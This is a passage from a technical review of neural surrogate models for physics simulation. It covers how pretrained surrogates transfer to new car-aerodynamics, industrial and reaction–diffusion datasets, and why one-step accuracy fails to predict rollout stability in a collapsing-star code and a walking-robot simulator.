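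On a second path, the atom pushes into the interior of a layer and severely distorts the crystal. Here the version trained from scratch had the smallest error, and the other three greatly overestimated the barrier. Cao and Clancy attribute this to chance, because that version's energies were unreliable in general but happened to be less wrong in this region. One path in one material is too little evidence that training from scratch transfers better.

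When one layer slid over another, the unchanged pretrained version gave the most reasonable barrier, and both fine-tuned versions underestimated it. A different version was therefore best for each of the three kinds of motion, although all three versions had the same built-in symmetries. Those symmetries rule out some wrong answers, but which of the remaining answers a model gives still depends on its training data and starting weights.

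### Does any architecture win everywhere?

*Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen kinds of surrogate on the REALM benchmark's 11 datasets of burning and exploding gases, and none was best on all of them. FFNO, a version of the FNO that filters each spatial direction separately, was usually the best on regular grids. DeepONet, which predicts each point separately, did badly on these grids but had the lowest errors on all the irregular meshes.

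Mao and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how well a model's inductive bias matches the mesh, not on its number of parameters. The benchmark supports the claim about inductive bias better than the claim about parameters, because it kept the models' capacities roughly similar and didn't test large differences in size. DeepONet's reversal is also less clear than it looks, because FFNO and the best convolutional model were not compared with it on the irregular meshes. The tests used new conditions within each scenario, such as other combinations of turbulence and pressure, so they show more about which designs suit which problems than about how those designs handle a major shift.

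The benchmark also shows that a model can score well while missing some of the physics. In a detonation, the shock front leaves a pattern of cells whose size matters to engineers. Several models' predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the reference but got the change in average cell size wrong. This can happen because large structures dominate the correlation. If a field consists of a long wave of height 1 and a short wave of height 0.5, a model that reproduces the long wave and omits the short one still has a correlation of 0.89.

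*Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (Shikhman, 2026) gives the most direct comparison across kinds of shift. Shikhman trained 50 copies each of an FNO, a CNO and a DeepONet-style model on each of five equations, for a total of 750 models. The FNO had the lowest in-distribution error on every equation. He then divided each model's worst error under a shift by its in-distribution error.

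| Equation | Shift | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | New resolution or disturbed inputs | CNO | FNO |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger (waves) | New resolution | FNO and DeepONet, almost unchanged | CNO |
| Black–Scholes (option prices) | New type of option payoff | DeepONet | CNO |

Shikhman suggests an explanation for each result, which he presents as consistent with the measurements but not proven. The solutions of the Poisson equation consist mostly of long waves, which suits the FNO until rougher inputs make local detail important. DeepONet's separate branch network for the input function may help when the payoff function changes.

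A ratio or transfer gap can be small simply because the model was already inaccurate in distribution. The CNO had the worst in-distribution error on the Poisson equation, and DeepONet had the worst on Black–Scholes, so their small ratios do not show that they were the most accurate models in the target regime.

Even within fluid dynamics, the favoured design depends on the application. Graph networks did poorly on REALM's irregular meshes, and the transformer Transolver lagged on its three-dimensional grids. In *Evaluation of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning Architectures for Aerodynamical Predictions*, however, Scherz, Hines and Bekemeyer (2026) tested four models on the pressure over wing sections and a complete aircraft, and singled out a graph network and Transolver as promising.

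## Does a pretrained surrogate carry over to a new dataset?

Training a surrogate for a new kind of car takes many compute-intensive simulations, so a design team would rather adapt an existing surrogate. This approach works in image and language processing, where a model pretrained on a large dataset often needs little new data for a new task. Nerrise and colleagues tested it on five surrogates that predict the pressure and friction on a car's surface. All five were pretrained on the same 436 simulations from DrivAerML, a dataset of variants of one notchback car. The target datasets came from four independent simulation projects.

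| Dataset | Shapes | Solver | Turbulence method | Air speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML (source) | One notchback car, varied | OpenFOAM | DDES | 38.9 m/s |
| DrivAerNet++ | Fastback, notchback and estate cars | OpenFOAM | RANS | 30 m/s |
| SHIFT-SUV | Quarter-scale sport utility vehicles | Luminary Cloud | DDES | 50 m/s |
| AhmedML | Simplified car-like blocks | OpenFOAM | DDES | 1 m/s |
| WindsorML | Square-backed blocks | Volcano ScaLES | LES | 40 m/s |

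RANS computes an average flow and models how all the turbulence affects it. LES computes the larger eddies directly, and DDES does so only away from the surface.

The researchers converted the datasets to common units and conventions. The main exception is that they kept WindsorML's vertical axis, which differs from that of the other datasets, so the surrogates receive its bodies turned on their side. Some of the error on this dataset may therefore come from a mismatch that an engineer could easily correct.

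### Accuracy before any adaptation

The next table gives the relative L2 error in pressure on 48 held-out DrivAerML cars, and then on the target datasets without further training.

| Surrogate | Source | DrivAerNet++ | SHIFT-SUV | AhmedML | WindsorML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoTransolver | 0.037 | 1.271 | 0.845 | 0.988 | 0.744 |
| Transolver | 0.042 | 1.020 | 0.733 | 1.041 | 0.794 |
| DoMINO | 0.186 | 0.794 | 0.687 | 1.242 | 1.519 |
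| GINO | 0.268 | 0.865 | 0.582 | 1.043 | 0.790 |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 0.278 | 1.194 | 1.110 | 2.036 | 0.900 |
| True average pressure everywhere | – | 0.771 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.694 |
| Rank correlation with source error | – | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

GeoTransolver had the lowest error on the source dataset and the highest on DrivAerNet++. DoMINO had the lowest error on DrivAerNet++, although its error on the source dataset was five times GeoTransolver's.

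The rank correlations were calculated from the errors in the table, and Nerrise and colleagues do not report them. Five models are too few to establish a relation or rule one out. Of the 120 ways to order five models, five give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a single dataset would show a correlation that high by chance about 4% of the time. With four independent datasets, the chance of at least one such correlation rises to 16%.

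The size of the errors matters more than their order. In nine of the 20 cases, the surrogate did worse than predicting zero everywhere. In 16 of the 20, it did no better than a forecast that assigns every point on a car that car's true average pressure. This forecast can't be made in practice because it requires knowing the true pressures, but it contains no information about where the pressure is high or low. An engineer who used source error to choose among these surrogates would have been choosing mostly among unusable models.

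Source error predicted target error better once the surrogates had trained on ten simulations from each target dataset. The rank correlation between the two was then 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, in the order of the table's columns. Either GeoTransolver or Transolver had the lowest error on each dataset. A low source error may therefore indicate an architecture that learns car aerodynamics well, even when the weights it learned from the source dataset fail on other datasets.

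### Was the pretraining worth anything?

Fine-tuning a GeoTransolver pretrained on DrivAerML with ten new simulations reduced its error on WindsorML from 0.744 to 0.244. This improvement could come from the pretraining or from the new simulations alone, so Nerrise and colleagues also trained the same architecture from random weights on the same ten simulations. That model's error was 0.173, so the pretrained model's error was 41% higher.

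They repeated this comparison for five surrogates, four datasets and two quantities, pressure and wall shear stress (the friction of the air on the surface). Fine-tuning had the lower error in only 17 of the 40 comparisons. It had the lower error in five of eight for Transolver but only one of eight for GeoTransolver, the most accurate surrogate on the source dataset.

Fine-tuning can also improve the predicted fields while making the prediction an engineer needs less accurate. On SHIFT-SUV, fine-tuned DoMINO predicted both pressure and wall shear stress better than DoMINO trained from scratch, but its drag error was higher, at 3.9% compared with 1.3%.

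The benefit of pretraining depends on how many target simulations are available. The clearest example is AB-UPT, a transformer surrogate that the researchers tested separately because it needs extra mesh data. These are its pressure errors on AhmedML:

| Target simulations | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.882 |
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.325 |
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.126 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 0.054 |
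| 40 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| 150 | 0.067 | 0.066 |

Pretraining helped when there were almost no target data, but the fine-tuned surrogate and the one trained from scratch were both too inaccurate in that case to be of much use. With 20 simulations, the fine-tuned surrogate had twice the error of the one trained from scratch.

The matrix surrogate for the string suggests one way pretraining can do harm. In directions the new data do not cover, the surrogate would keep its pretrained error, which may be larger than the relative error of 1 from starting at zero. The car surrogates do not follow such a simple rule. Pretraining clearly hurt GeoTransolver on WindsorML, although its zero-shot error was below 1, and helped Transolver on DrivAerNet++, although its zero-shot error was slightly above 1.

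The learning rate may also have contributed. For most of the surrogates, the fine-tuned version used a rate 20 times smaller than the version trained from scratch, because large steps would quickly overwrite the pretrained weights. The researchers trained both versions until their validation error stopped improving, but a different rate might have changed some of the closer results.

### Similar shapes with different physics

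Pretraining presumably helps most when the new cars resemble those used for pretraining. To measure resemblance, Nerrise and colleagues scaled every body to the same length and sampled 1,024 points on its surface. The distance between two bodies is the average distance from a point on one to the nearest point on the other, taken in both directions. The table gives the median distance from a target body to the closest DrivAerML training car, and how often fine-tuning beat training from scratch on pressure, wall shear stress or drag.

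| Dataset | Distance, in body lengths | Wins for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ | 0.020 | 9 of 15 |
| SHIFT-SUV | 0.022 | 5 of 15 |
| WindsorML | 0.034 | 4 of 15 |
| AhmedML | 0.036 | 5 of 15 |

SHIFT-SUV is almost as close to the source as DrivAerNet++ is, but pretraining helped no more often on SHIFT-SUV than on AhmedML. The distance depends only on shape, so a small distance reduces the coverage term of the bound described earlier but not the physics term.

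The measure is also coarse. Two random samples of 1,024 points from the same car would lie roughly 0.02 body lengths apart, because that is about the usual gap between a point in one sample and its nearest neighbour in the other. Held-out DrivAerML cars have a median distance of 0.018 from the training cars. The measure therefore barely separates DrivAerNet++ cars from other DrivAerML cars, even though Transolver's error was 24 times higher on DrivAerNet++.

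### Losing the source, and keeping it

Fine-tuning also made the surrogates less accurate on DrivAerML, the dataset they were pretrained on. Transolver's error on DrivAerML rose from 0.042 to 0.350 after fine-tuning on ten DrivAerNet++ simulations. GINO's rose from 0.268 to 0.867 after ten WindsorML simulations, almost as high as the 0.901 of a GINO that had never trained on DrivAerML. Fine-tuning on more simulations often increased the error further, and Transolver's reached 0.646 after 80 WindsorML simulations.

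This happens because the fine-tuning loss contains only target cases, so it does not penalise new errors on the source. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes source simulations back into training. Nerrise and colleagues developed GeoReplay, a version intended to prevent the source data from interfering with the target.

GeoReplay selects source cars at random but favours those shaped like the target cars. At each step it computes two gradients, g_T from target simulations and g_S from source simulations. Each gives the direction in which a small change to the weights affects the error most. GeoReplay rescales g_S to the length of g_T and multiplies it by the cosine of the angle between them, or by zero if the cosine is negative. It then multiplies the result by a fixed strength and adds it to g_T. For example, if g_T = (1, 0) and the strength is 1, a source gradient of (0.6, 0.8) has a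 cosine of 0.6 and contributes (0.36, 0.48). A source gradient of (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of −0.6, so it contributes nothing, because a small step to reduce the source error would increase the target error.

With GeoReplay, Transolver's source error after adapting to DrivAerNet++ was 0.096 instead of 0.350, and its target error was unchanged at 0.197. GeoReplay reduced the source error in 77 of 80 combinations of surrogate, dataset and number of simulations. With ten target simulations, its target error was within 0.01 of the error from ordinary fine-tuning in 19 of 20 cases.

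Most of the benefit came from replay itself. Plain replay, which samples source cars uniformly and always uses their gradient, gave Transolver a source error of 0.072 and a target error of 0.200 in the same example. GeoReplay's advantage was clearer on SHIFT-SUV, where Transolver's target error was 0.098 with GeoReplay and 0.113 with plain replay.

Replay cannot make a surrogate accurate on two datasets that give different outputs for the same input. Suppose a surrogate predicts y = wx, the source rule is y = 2x and the target rule is y = 3x. Fine-tuning moves w from 2 to 3, which makes the source predictions 50% too high. Plain replay with equal weights settles at 2.5, which is wrong for both. GeoReplay would discard the opposing source gradient and end at 3. The car surrogates stayed accurate on both datasets, so a car's shape presumably indicated which dataset it came from. Replay also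 left the target error almost unchanged, so it did not make fine-tuning more competitive with training from scratch.

### Shifts within one factory process

The car datasets change shape and physics together. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the solver fixed within each of four industrial tasks: rolling hot metal slabs, bending metal sheets, and designing electric motor rotors and electronics heatsinks. Engineers named the most important input parameter for each task, and the researchers divided its range into separate source and target regions at three levels of difficulty. The surrogates receive the parameters as input, so these are input shifts.

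The table gives normalised RMSE at medium difficulty. PointNet processes each mesh point together with a summary of the whole mesh, and GraphSAGE is a graph network.

| Task | Surrogate | Source | Target | Target after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | GraphSAGE | 0.025 | 0.262 | 0.199 |
| Hot rolling | Transolver | 0.028 | 0.939 | 0.679 |
| Sheet forming | Transolver | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.055 |
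| Electric motor | Transolver | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Heatsink | Transolver | 0.225 | 0.560 | 0.400 |
| Heatsink | PointNet | 0.428 | 0.490 | 0.365 |

Even with one solver, choosing a surrogate by its source error could lead to the wrong choice. On the heatsink, PointNet had the highest source error of the four surrogates tested and the lowest target error. Transolver had almost no transfer gap on sheet forming and the electric motor, but on hot rolling its error rose more than thirtyfold, although its source error was close to GraphSAGE's.

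Setinek and colleagues also measured how easily a classifier could distinguish source outputs from target outputs, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). The score was about 1.8 for hot rolling and the heatsink, 0.9 for sheet forming and 0.3 for the motor, so the gap was largest where the outputs differed most. A builder could not compute this score in advance, because it requires the target outputs.

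The last column of the table shows the effect of unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses target inputs but no target outputs. This suits engineering because the dimensions of a new part are easy to list, but simulating the part takes a lot of computation. In these surrogates, a small network converts the input parameters into an internal representation. The adaptation methods add a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for any difference between the distributions of source and target representations.

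Matching the source and target representations does not provide the missing target outputs. If all the source slabs are rolled lightly and all the target slabs heavily, a representation that makes the two groups look alike may hide how heavily each slab was rolled, which determines how much the metal deforms.

With adaptation, the average target error fell by about a quarter in each row of the table, but this probably overstates the benefit. For GraphSAGE on hot rolling, the errors in individual quantities such as stress and temperature fell by only 3% to 14%. The average source error fell by 20%, although no individual source error fell by more than about 3%. An average should not fall so much more than any of its parts, so the figures with and without adaptation may not use the same scale.

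Engineers also care about particular parts of a field. In sheet forming, adaptation lowered Transolver's average error but raised its stress error along the sheet's central line from 0.032 to 0.132.

### Choosing a model without target answers

A builder who uses domain adaptation has to choose the weight of the penalty. Ordinary validation cannot measure the weight's effect on the target, because there are no target outputs to compare with. Setinek and colleagues tested three ways to choose. The simplest picks the version with the lowest validation error on the source data. Importance-weighted validation counts errors more heavily on source cases that resemble the target, and deep embedded validation does something similar using the model's internal representation. For comparison, they also made the choice using the target outputs.

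The table gives GraphSAGE's target error on hot rolling for four adaptation methods, averaged over four training runs. Without adaptation, the error was 0.262.

| Adaptation method | Lowest source error | Importance-weighted | Deep embedded | Target answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CORAL | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.214 | 0.197 |
| DARE-GRAM | 0.304 | 0.224 | 1.189 | 0.209 |
| DANN | 0.555 | 0.509 | 0.885 | 0.195 |
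| CMD | 1.031 | 0.294 | 1.934 | 0.209 |

Every entry in this table has a source error of 0.020 or 0.021, but the target errors range from 0.195 to 1.934. The worst choice was seven times worse than no adaptation. Many of the high averages come from training runs that varied widely, with some producing good models and others very bad ones.

Importance weighting multiplies the error on each source case by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of how often the input occurs in the target to how often it occurs in the source. This gives the correct target error if every target input can also occur in the source. In *SIMSHIFT* the two regions do not overlap, so the true ratio is zero at every source case. Any useful weights must therefore come from an imperfect estimate of the ratio, and they are not guaranteed to favour the right model.

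Deep CORAL worked with all three label-free methods on this task, but Setinek and colleagues found no combination of adaptation and selection methods that was best across tasks and surrogates. For the adapted errors in the earlier table, they used target errors to choose the best combination for each surrogate. An engineer without target simulations could not have made that choice reliably.

### Pretraining on five equations

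Si and Yan (2026), in *RD-JEPA*, report a case in which pretraining clearly helped. They studied reaction–diffusion equations, which describe how two substances spread and react, and can produce spots, waves and spirals. All have the form

∂u/∂t = D∇²u + R(u),

where u contains the two concentrations, D∇²u describes how they spread and R(u) how they react. The researchers pretrained one model on five equations with different reaction terms, using 1,000 simulated trajectories of each. They then adapted it to three equations with reaction terms that were absent from pretraining: Lambda–Omega, Barkley and Oregonator.

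During pretraining, an encoder network converts four consecutive frames into an internal representation. A second network, the predictor, uses this representation to predict that of a later frame. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produces the target for that prediction, so the model never has to reconstruct the concentrations. To adapt the model to a new equation, Si and Yan kept the encoder fixed, continued training the predictor, and trained a new decoder to turn the predictor's output into concentrations. They trained on one, five or ten trajectories from the new equation and tested on 300 others.

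The comparison models were five other architectures trained from scratch on the same trajectories. The table gives the relative L2 error, averaged over the next five frames.

| Equation | Training trajectories | RD-JEPA | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda–Omega | 1 | 12.2% | 19.2% |
| Lambda–Omega | 10 | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| Barkley | 1 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| Barkley | 10 | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| Oregonator | 1 | 11.4% | 26.0% |
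| Oregonator | 10 | 4.1% | 13.4% |

These results could come from a better architecture rather than from pretraining, so Si and Yan also trained the full RD-JEPA architecture from random weights, with the same trajectories, loss and number of training steps. The pretrained version had a lower error for all three equations and all three amounts of data. In the car experiments, by contrast, fine-tuned models often did worse than models trained from random weights.

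The control has limitations. It had to train its large encoder on as little as one trajectory, and both versions stopped training after 5,000 steps even if they were still improving. The researchers ran the pretraining only once, so another run might transfer better or worse. They did not test the model without adaptation, in a rollout, or with more than ten trajectories. AB-UPT also benefited from pretraining when data was very limited, but fell behind with more data.

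### Why one succeeded where the other often failed

One difference is the information in the input. A car surrogate receives a shape, which doesn't indicate which solver or turbulence method will produce the answer. RD-JEPA receives four consecutive frames, which contain information about the unknown reaction term because they show how the concentrations are changing. Si and Yan also tested a version that receives only the latest frame and lacks the encoder and predictor. It did worse on every new equation, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the extra frames because the encoder and predictor were removed too.

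The equations also have more in common than the car datasets do. All eight combine diffusion with a reaction at each point, and Si and Yan simulated them with broadly similar methods and stored the results on grids of the same size. A model can reuse what it learned about diffusion while it adapts to a new reaction. The car datasets all involve air flowing around a body, but each project made its own choices about how to approximate it.

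Variety in the pretraining data may matter too. RD-JEPA was pretrained on five equations, whereas the car surrogates were pretrained on variants of one car, all simulated the same way. Nerrise and colleagues cite another fluid-dynamics study in which pretraining across different shapes, boundary conditions and levels of simulation detail did beat training from scratch.

However, varied training data was not enough for a model to transfer without data from the target. When Nerrise and colleagues trained Transolver and GeoTransolver on all five car datasets together, the error on DrivAerML fell by 12% to 13%, and the errors on the other datasets changed by at most 6%. But when they left one dataset out of training, the error on that dataset was 6 to 20 times that of a model trained on it. The earlier reionization networks, trained on several simulators, also remained less accurate on simulators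 left out of training.

No experiment has yet separated these explanations for the car surrogates. To test variety directly, one could pretrain a surrogate on four of the car datasets, fine-tune it on a few simulations from the fifth, and compare it with the same architecture trained from scratch on those simulations.

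## Why does a surrogate that is accurate one step ahead fail when it is run?

In the cases so far, the surrogate left its source regime because the car, the grid or the solver changed. A surrogate that steps through time can also leave it without any such change, because each prediction in a rollout becomes the next input.

Suppose the state of a system includes a quantity b that is zero in every recorded state. The reference process would halve any nonzero b at each step, but the recordings contain no examples of this. A surrogate trained on them might learn to multiply b by 1.5 and add 0.001. Its error in b is then 0.001 on every held-out state.

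In a rollout, the first prediction has b = 0.001, which is unlike any recorded state. The surrogate maps this input to 0.0025, whereas the reference process would map it to 0.0005, so the one-step error has doubled to 0.002. The next input is further from the data, and its error is larger again. After 10 steps b has reached 0.11, and after 20 steps 6.6. If a second surrogate had the same error of 0.001 and the same test score but had learned to halve b, b would never exceed 0.002.

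*SJEPA* (2026) gives a bound on how large the error in a rollout can become. Let δ be the largest one-step error and L the surrogate's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Starting from an exact state, the error after h steps is at most

δ (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)).

With δ = 0.001 and 100 steps, this gives 0.02 if L = 0.95, 0.1 if L = 1, and 2.6 if L = 1.05. A test score does not measure L, and it only partly measures δ, because δ must hold at every state the rollout might reach. In the example, the error is 0.001 only where b = 0.

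In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow even under the true equations. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) points out that an accurate surrogate of such a system must amplify errors too. But in every architecture tested in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026), the error grew faster than the system's own chaos implied, so the surrogates added some amplification of their own.

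### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Errors can accumulate even if the surrogate does not amplify them. Suppose each step adds an error of about 0.001 with a random sign. The errors partly cancel, so after 10,000 steps their sum is typically about 0.1. If the surrogate also has a bias of 0.00025 that always points the same way, the bias adds up to 2.5 over the same steps. The bias is a quarter as large as the random error at each step, but its sum exceeds the typical sum of the random errors after 16 steps.

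In molecular simulations, the effect of a force error also depends on how the atoms move. In *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran a 474-atom simulation of a lithium surface and a battery electrolyte twice from the same structure, but started the atoms moving in different directions each time. One run had an 11.6% larger maximum force error than the other, but the error added 36.1% less energy. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) shows that, in theory, a potential without built-in physical constraints can have arbitrarily small average errors in energy and force and still sample an almost completely wrong distribution of states.

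### A collapsing star

Thümmler and Kuroda tested a surrogate inside a code that simulates the collapse of a massive star's core. The code's solver calculates how neutrinos and matter exchange energy and momentum in every grid cell at every time step. They trained a network on 2.74 million recorded calls to this solver and then replaced the solver with it. On held-out calls, the network's R² was 0.982 for the electron fraction (electrons per proton or neutron) and 0.87 to 0.94 for the other outputs they report. The simulation crashed within two time steps, whereas a full collapse, up to the core's rebound, takes 53,203.

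To find the cause, they replaced some of the network's outputs with "no change".

| Outputs the network controlled | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| None | 300, without a crash |
| Electron fraction, entropy and radiation | About 170 |
| All, including energy and momentum | 2 |

The immediate cause of the crash was the network's error in the energy of the matter. The true change in energy was exactly zero in 59% of cell updates and never more than 0.03%, while the network's error was about 5,500 times a typical true change. The code uses the energy to calculate the density, and at that stage a 5% error in energy caused a hundredfold collapse in density. The R² of 0.982 was for a different output, and the score for energy, which was at least 0.87, would not have given much warning either.

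Thümmler and Kuroda fixed this by having the network predict the entropy and electron fraction, and calculating the energy from them with the solver's own formula. The simulation then lasted 102 steps, but a slow drift remained. The states in the loop were 73 times farther from the real data than real states are from each other, and their entropy reached 62, compared with a maximum of 7.8 in the real data. A network trained on 2.3 million records from all the cells still crashed after about 100 steps, because no real trajectory contains such states.

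The drift came from a directed bias. Early in the collapse, the true electron fraction stays almost constant at 0.443, but the network's small errors gradually lowered it to 0.384. This softened the matter, and the core contracted too quickly. The bias also appeared in six other stars, where the average signed error in the electron fraction was 0.60 to 0.85 times the average absolute error. A ratio of 0 would mean that the errors cancel, and 1 that they all have the same sign. Even in a run that sent 99.88% of the cell updates back to the exact solver, the error in central density grew linearly to −19.9% by step 6,000. That run never crashed, so it would have passed a test that only counted how many steps a run completed.

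Some of the network's weaknesses did not come from feedback. When the researchers tested its one-step predictions on an independent simulation at higher resolution, R² stayed between 0.90 and 0.98 for the electron fraction but fell to between 0.06 and 0.32 for the change in energy. Training on both resolutions together made the energy predictions worse, lowering R² in a held-out dense regime from −0.08 to −0.92.

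### Choosing among fourteen networks

A builder may still want to know whether the network with the lowest one-step error will run longest before failing. Thümmler and Kuroda compared two families of networks, one trained on the two densest cells and the other on 128 cells across the star. They retrained a network from each family five times, changing only the random seed.

| Training cells | One-step error in electron fraction | Steps survived, five trainings |
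|---|---|---|
| Two densest | 0.150 | 70, 73, 75, 89, 102 |
| 128 across the star | 0.023 | 13, 21, 21, 26, 29 |

The networks with the larger error survived longer. They always failed in the outer region, which they had never seen, while the broadly trained networks always failed in the dense core. This difference between the families produced the rank correlation of +0.73 between error and survival mentioned earlier. Taken at face value, that correlation would be a reason to prefer the less accurate networks. Within the two families, the correlations were +0.60 and −0.31, neither distinguishable from chance.

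Survival varied so much that, with fourteen networks, the researchers could have detected only a strong relation. Doubling the network's width and giving more weight to the core cells had both looked harmful when they trained each version once, but neither made a detectable difference over five trainings. Even tiny numerical differences could affect survival. When the researchers ran the same weights through two programs whose outputs agreed to about 15 digits, the simulation passed 2,000 steps with one program and crashed at step 293 every time with the other.

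### Collecting the states the surrogate reaches

If a surrogate fails because its training data lack the states a rollout visits, one remedy is to add those states. The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert, such as a driver. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner that errs in a fraction ε of the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake may lead to states where it errs every time. For an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if the error rate stayed the same throughout.

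Their method, dataset aggregation, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current model and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert for the correct answer in each state.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier training data.
4. Retrain the model.

At the end, the builder keeps the version that performs best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes can then grow roughly in proportion to T if the expert can recover quickly from a mistake and some model can fit the combined data well.

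For a surrogate, the reference process supplies the correct outputs. When Thümmler and Kuroda deployed the latest network after each round, survival went from 102 steps to 150, 116, 286 and 163. Keeping the best network and giving more weight to recently visited states raised it to 557. They first had to discard about 7,000 of the 78,000 collected records because these came from states so close to a crash that their values were no longer finite.

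They also added a training penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to its own earlier outputs, which lowers L. The penalty lengthened survival by about 36% without reducing one-step accuracy. When it was combined with aggregation, one run lasted 2,625 steps, but five newly trained networks lasted only 666 to 1,862 steps. Their median was 1,086 steps, about 2% of the way to the core's rebound.

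In the next phase of the simulation, after the rebound, aggregation instead reduced mean survival from 64 steps to 6, and all five networks got worse. Thümmler and Kuroda suggest that learning to correct states from short, failing runs had made the networks less accurate on ordinary states.

### Training on rollouts

Rollout training runs the surrogate for several steps on its own predictions and compares them with the recorded trajectory in the loss, so it needs no new outputs from the reference process. According to *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024), this exposes the surrogate to states that it produces itself, which one-step training never does. *HERO* (2026), a variant that compares the current rollout with failed rollouts from earlier in training, improved long-range accuracy and kept rollouts stable for longer on nine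 sets of equations.

For the collapsing star, rollout training made no measurable difference before the rebound, probably because a single recorded trajectory contains little information about the states the loop visits. After the rebound, it kept the radiation error roughly flat over eight steps, while the ordinary network's error grew about fortyfold. The run lasted 65 steps before crashing, up from 31. The crash now began in a low-density outer cell, far from the two dense cells used for rollout training.

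The improvement came with a one-step error that was a few times higher. *Small Models, Strong Priors* reports the same trade-off, so a builder who selects a surrogate by one-step error may reject the one that performs better when it is run.

One-step training is sometimes the better choice. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* that, for linear systems, it gives the lowest error when there is enough data and the model observes the full state without noise. When information is missing or measurements are noisy, a model trained to predict many steps ahead directly can be much more accurate.

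For example, suppose a quantity keeps 90% of its value at each step, apart from random disturbances, and half the variance of each measurement is noise. The best one-step forecast multiplies the latest measurement by 0.45. Applying that rule ten times multiplies the measurement by 0.0003, while the best direct ten-step forecast multiplies it by 0.17. The rollout is wrong because it corrects for measurement noise at every step, when only the starting measurement contains any.

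### A simulator for a walking robot

Singh compared the two kinds of training on the Robotic World Model, a published network that predicts the motion of the ANYmal D robot 50 times a second. The data were ten episodes of simulated trotting, 200 seconds in total. Singh held out each episode in turn and tested networks trained on their own eight-step rollouts against two alternatives. One was trained to predict only one step ahead. The other, called teacher forcing, was trained on eight-step stretches but predicted each step from the true previous state. The table gives each alternative's error divided by the error of the rollout-trained network.

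| Training method | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps (2 s) | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Teacher forcing | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Both alternatives were better at one step and far worse later. At 368 steps, rollout training beat teacher forcing on all ten episodes.

To see why, Singh started two copies of each network from nearly identical internal states and measured how quickly they diverged. For networks trained one step ahead, the gap grew at a rate that would multiply it by 3.4 over two seconds. It shrank to about 40% of its original size for networks trained on eight-step rollouts, and to about 6% for those trained on 32-step rollouts. The original released network is an exception, because it amplifies small differences but still has low errors. It was trained on about 750 times as much data, possibly including these recordings.

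Singh measured 101 trained networks of this design. Across the 57 in the main comparison, the rank correlation between one-step and 100-step error was −0.50, so networks with lower one-step error tended to have higher 100-step error. The correlation was also negative for a multilayer perceptron (−0.69) and a transformer (−0.61), but it was +0.88 for a fourth design. Error eight steps ahead predicted 100-step error much better, with a correlation between 0.73 and 0.95 in every group.

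A one-step test can also miss damage to a good network. Singh compressed trained networks by removing the smallest weights ("pruning") or storing the weights less precisely, then measured how much of each network's advantage over a forecast of no change remained.

| Compression | 1 step | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 99.7% | 97% | 95% |
| 20% of weights removed | 97.4% | 80% | 57% |
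| 30% of weights removed | 90% | 39% | −41% |

Removing 30% of the network's weights barely changed its accuracy one step ahead, but by step 368 its predictions were worse than the trivial forecast. Brief fine-tuning restored its accuracy at every horizon.

### Better predictions, worse walking

People use this simulator to train controllers, so Singh also tested whether the resulting controllers could walk in Singh's own hand-built physics model of the robot. On a score for following speed commands without falling, the original authors' controller reached 0.94 and standing still scored 0.07. Two controllers that Singh trained inside the released network, with much less training, scored 0.61 and 0.57.

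Singh then fine-tuned the released network on data from the new physics model and tested 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the released network at one step and at eight steps, but only two did at 100 steps. In 13 of the 18, most of the controllers scored below 0.15. At the original learning rate, this happened in all eight copies given 20 or 80 fine-tuning steps and in one of the four given 5. The three copies with the lowest one-step error were all among the 13, as were the three with the lowest eight-step error.

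Accuracy over longer rollouts did not reliably predict walking. The rank correlation between accuracy at 100 steps and walking was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65. Another network, trained from scratch on six million steps from the physics model, had a lower error than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the original controller fell in 39% of its runs inside that network and in none inside the released one.

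All of these errors were measured along recorded commands, but a controller in training chooses its own commands. Some controllers that Singh trained inside other networks moved 6.6 to 7.9 times farther from the training data than the original controller did. The recording contained no falls, and the networks almost never predicted one, but these controllers fell in every test.

How well the original controller followed commands inside each simulator was a better predictor of the walking scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. However, this test requires a controller that already works, and it may only measure how far fine-tuning had moved each copy from the released network.

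The study covered one robot with one gait on flat ground. It used simulated data, and the hand-built physics model may differ from the real robot. All 18 copies came from the same network, so the results do not show how often better predictions lead to worse controllers elsewhere.

### When one-step error is still informative

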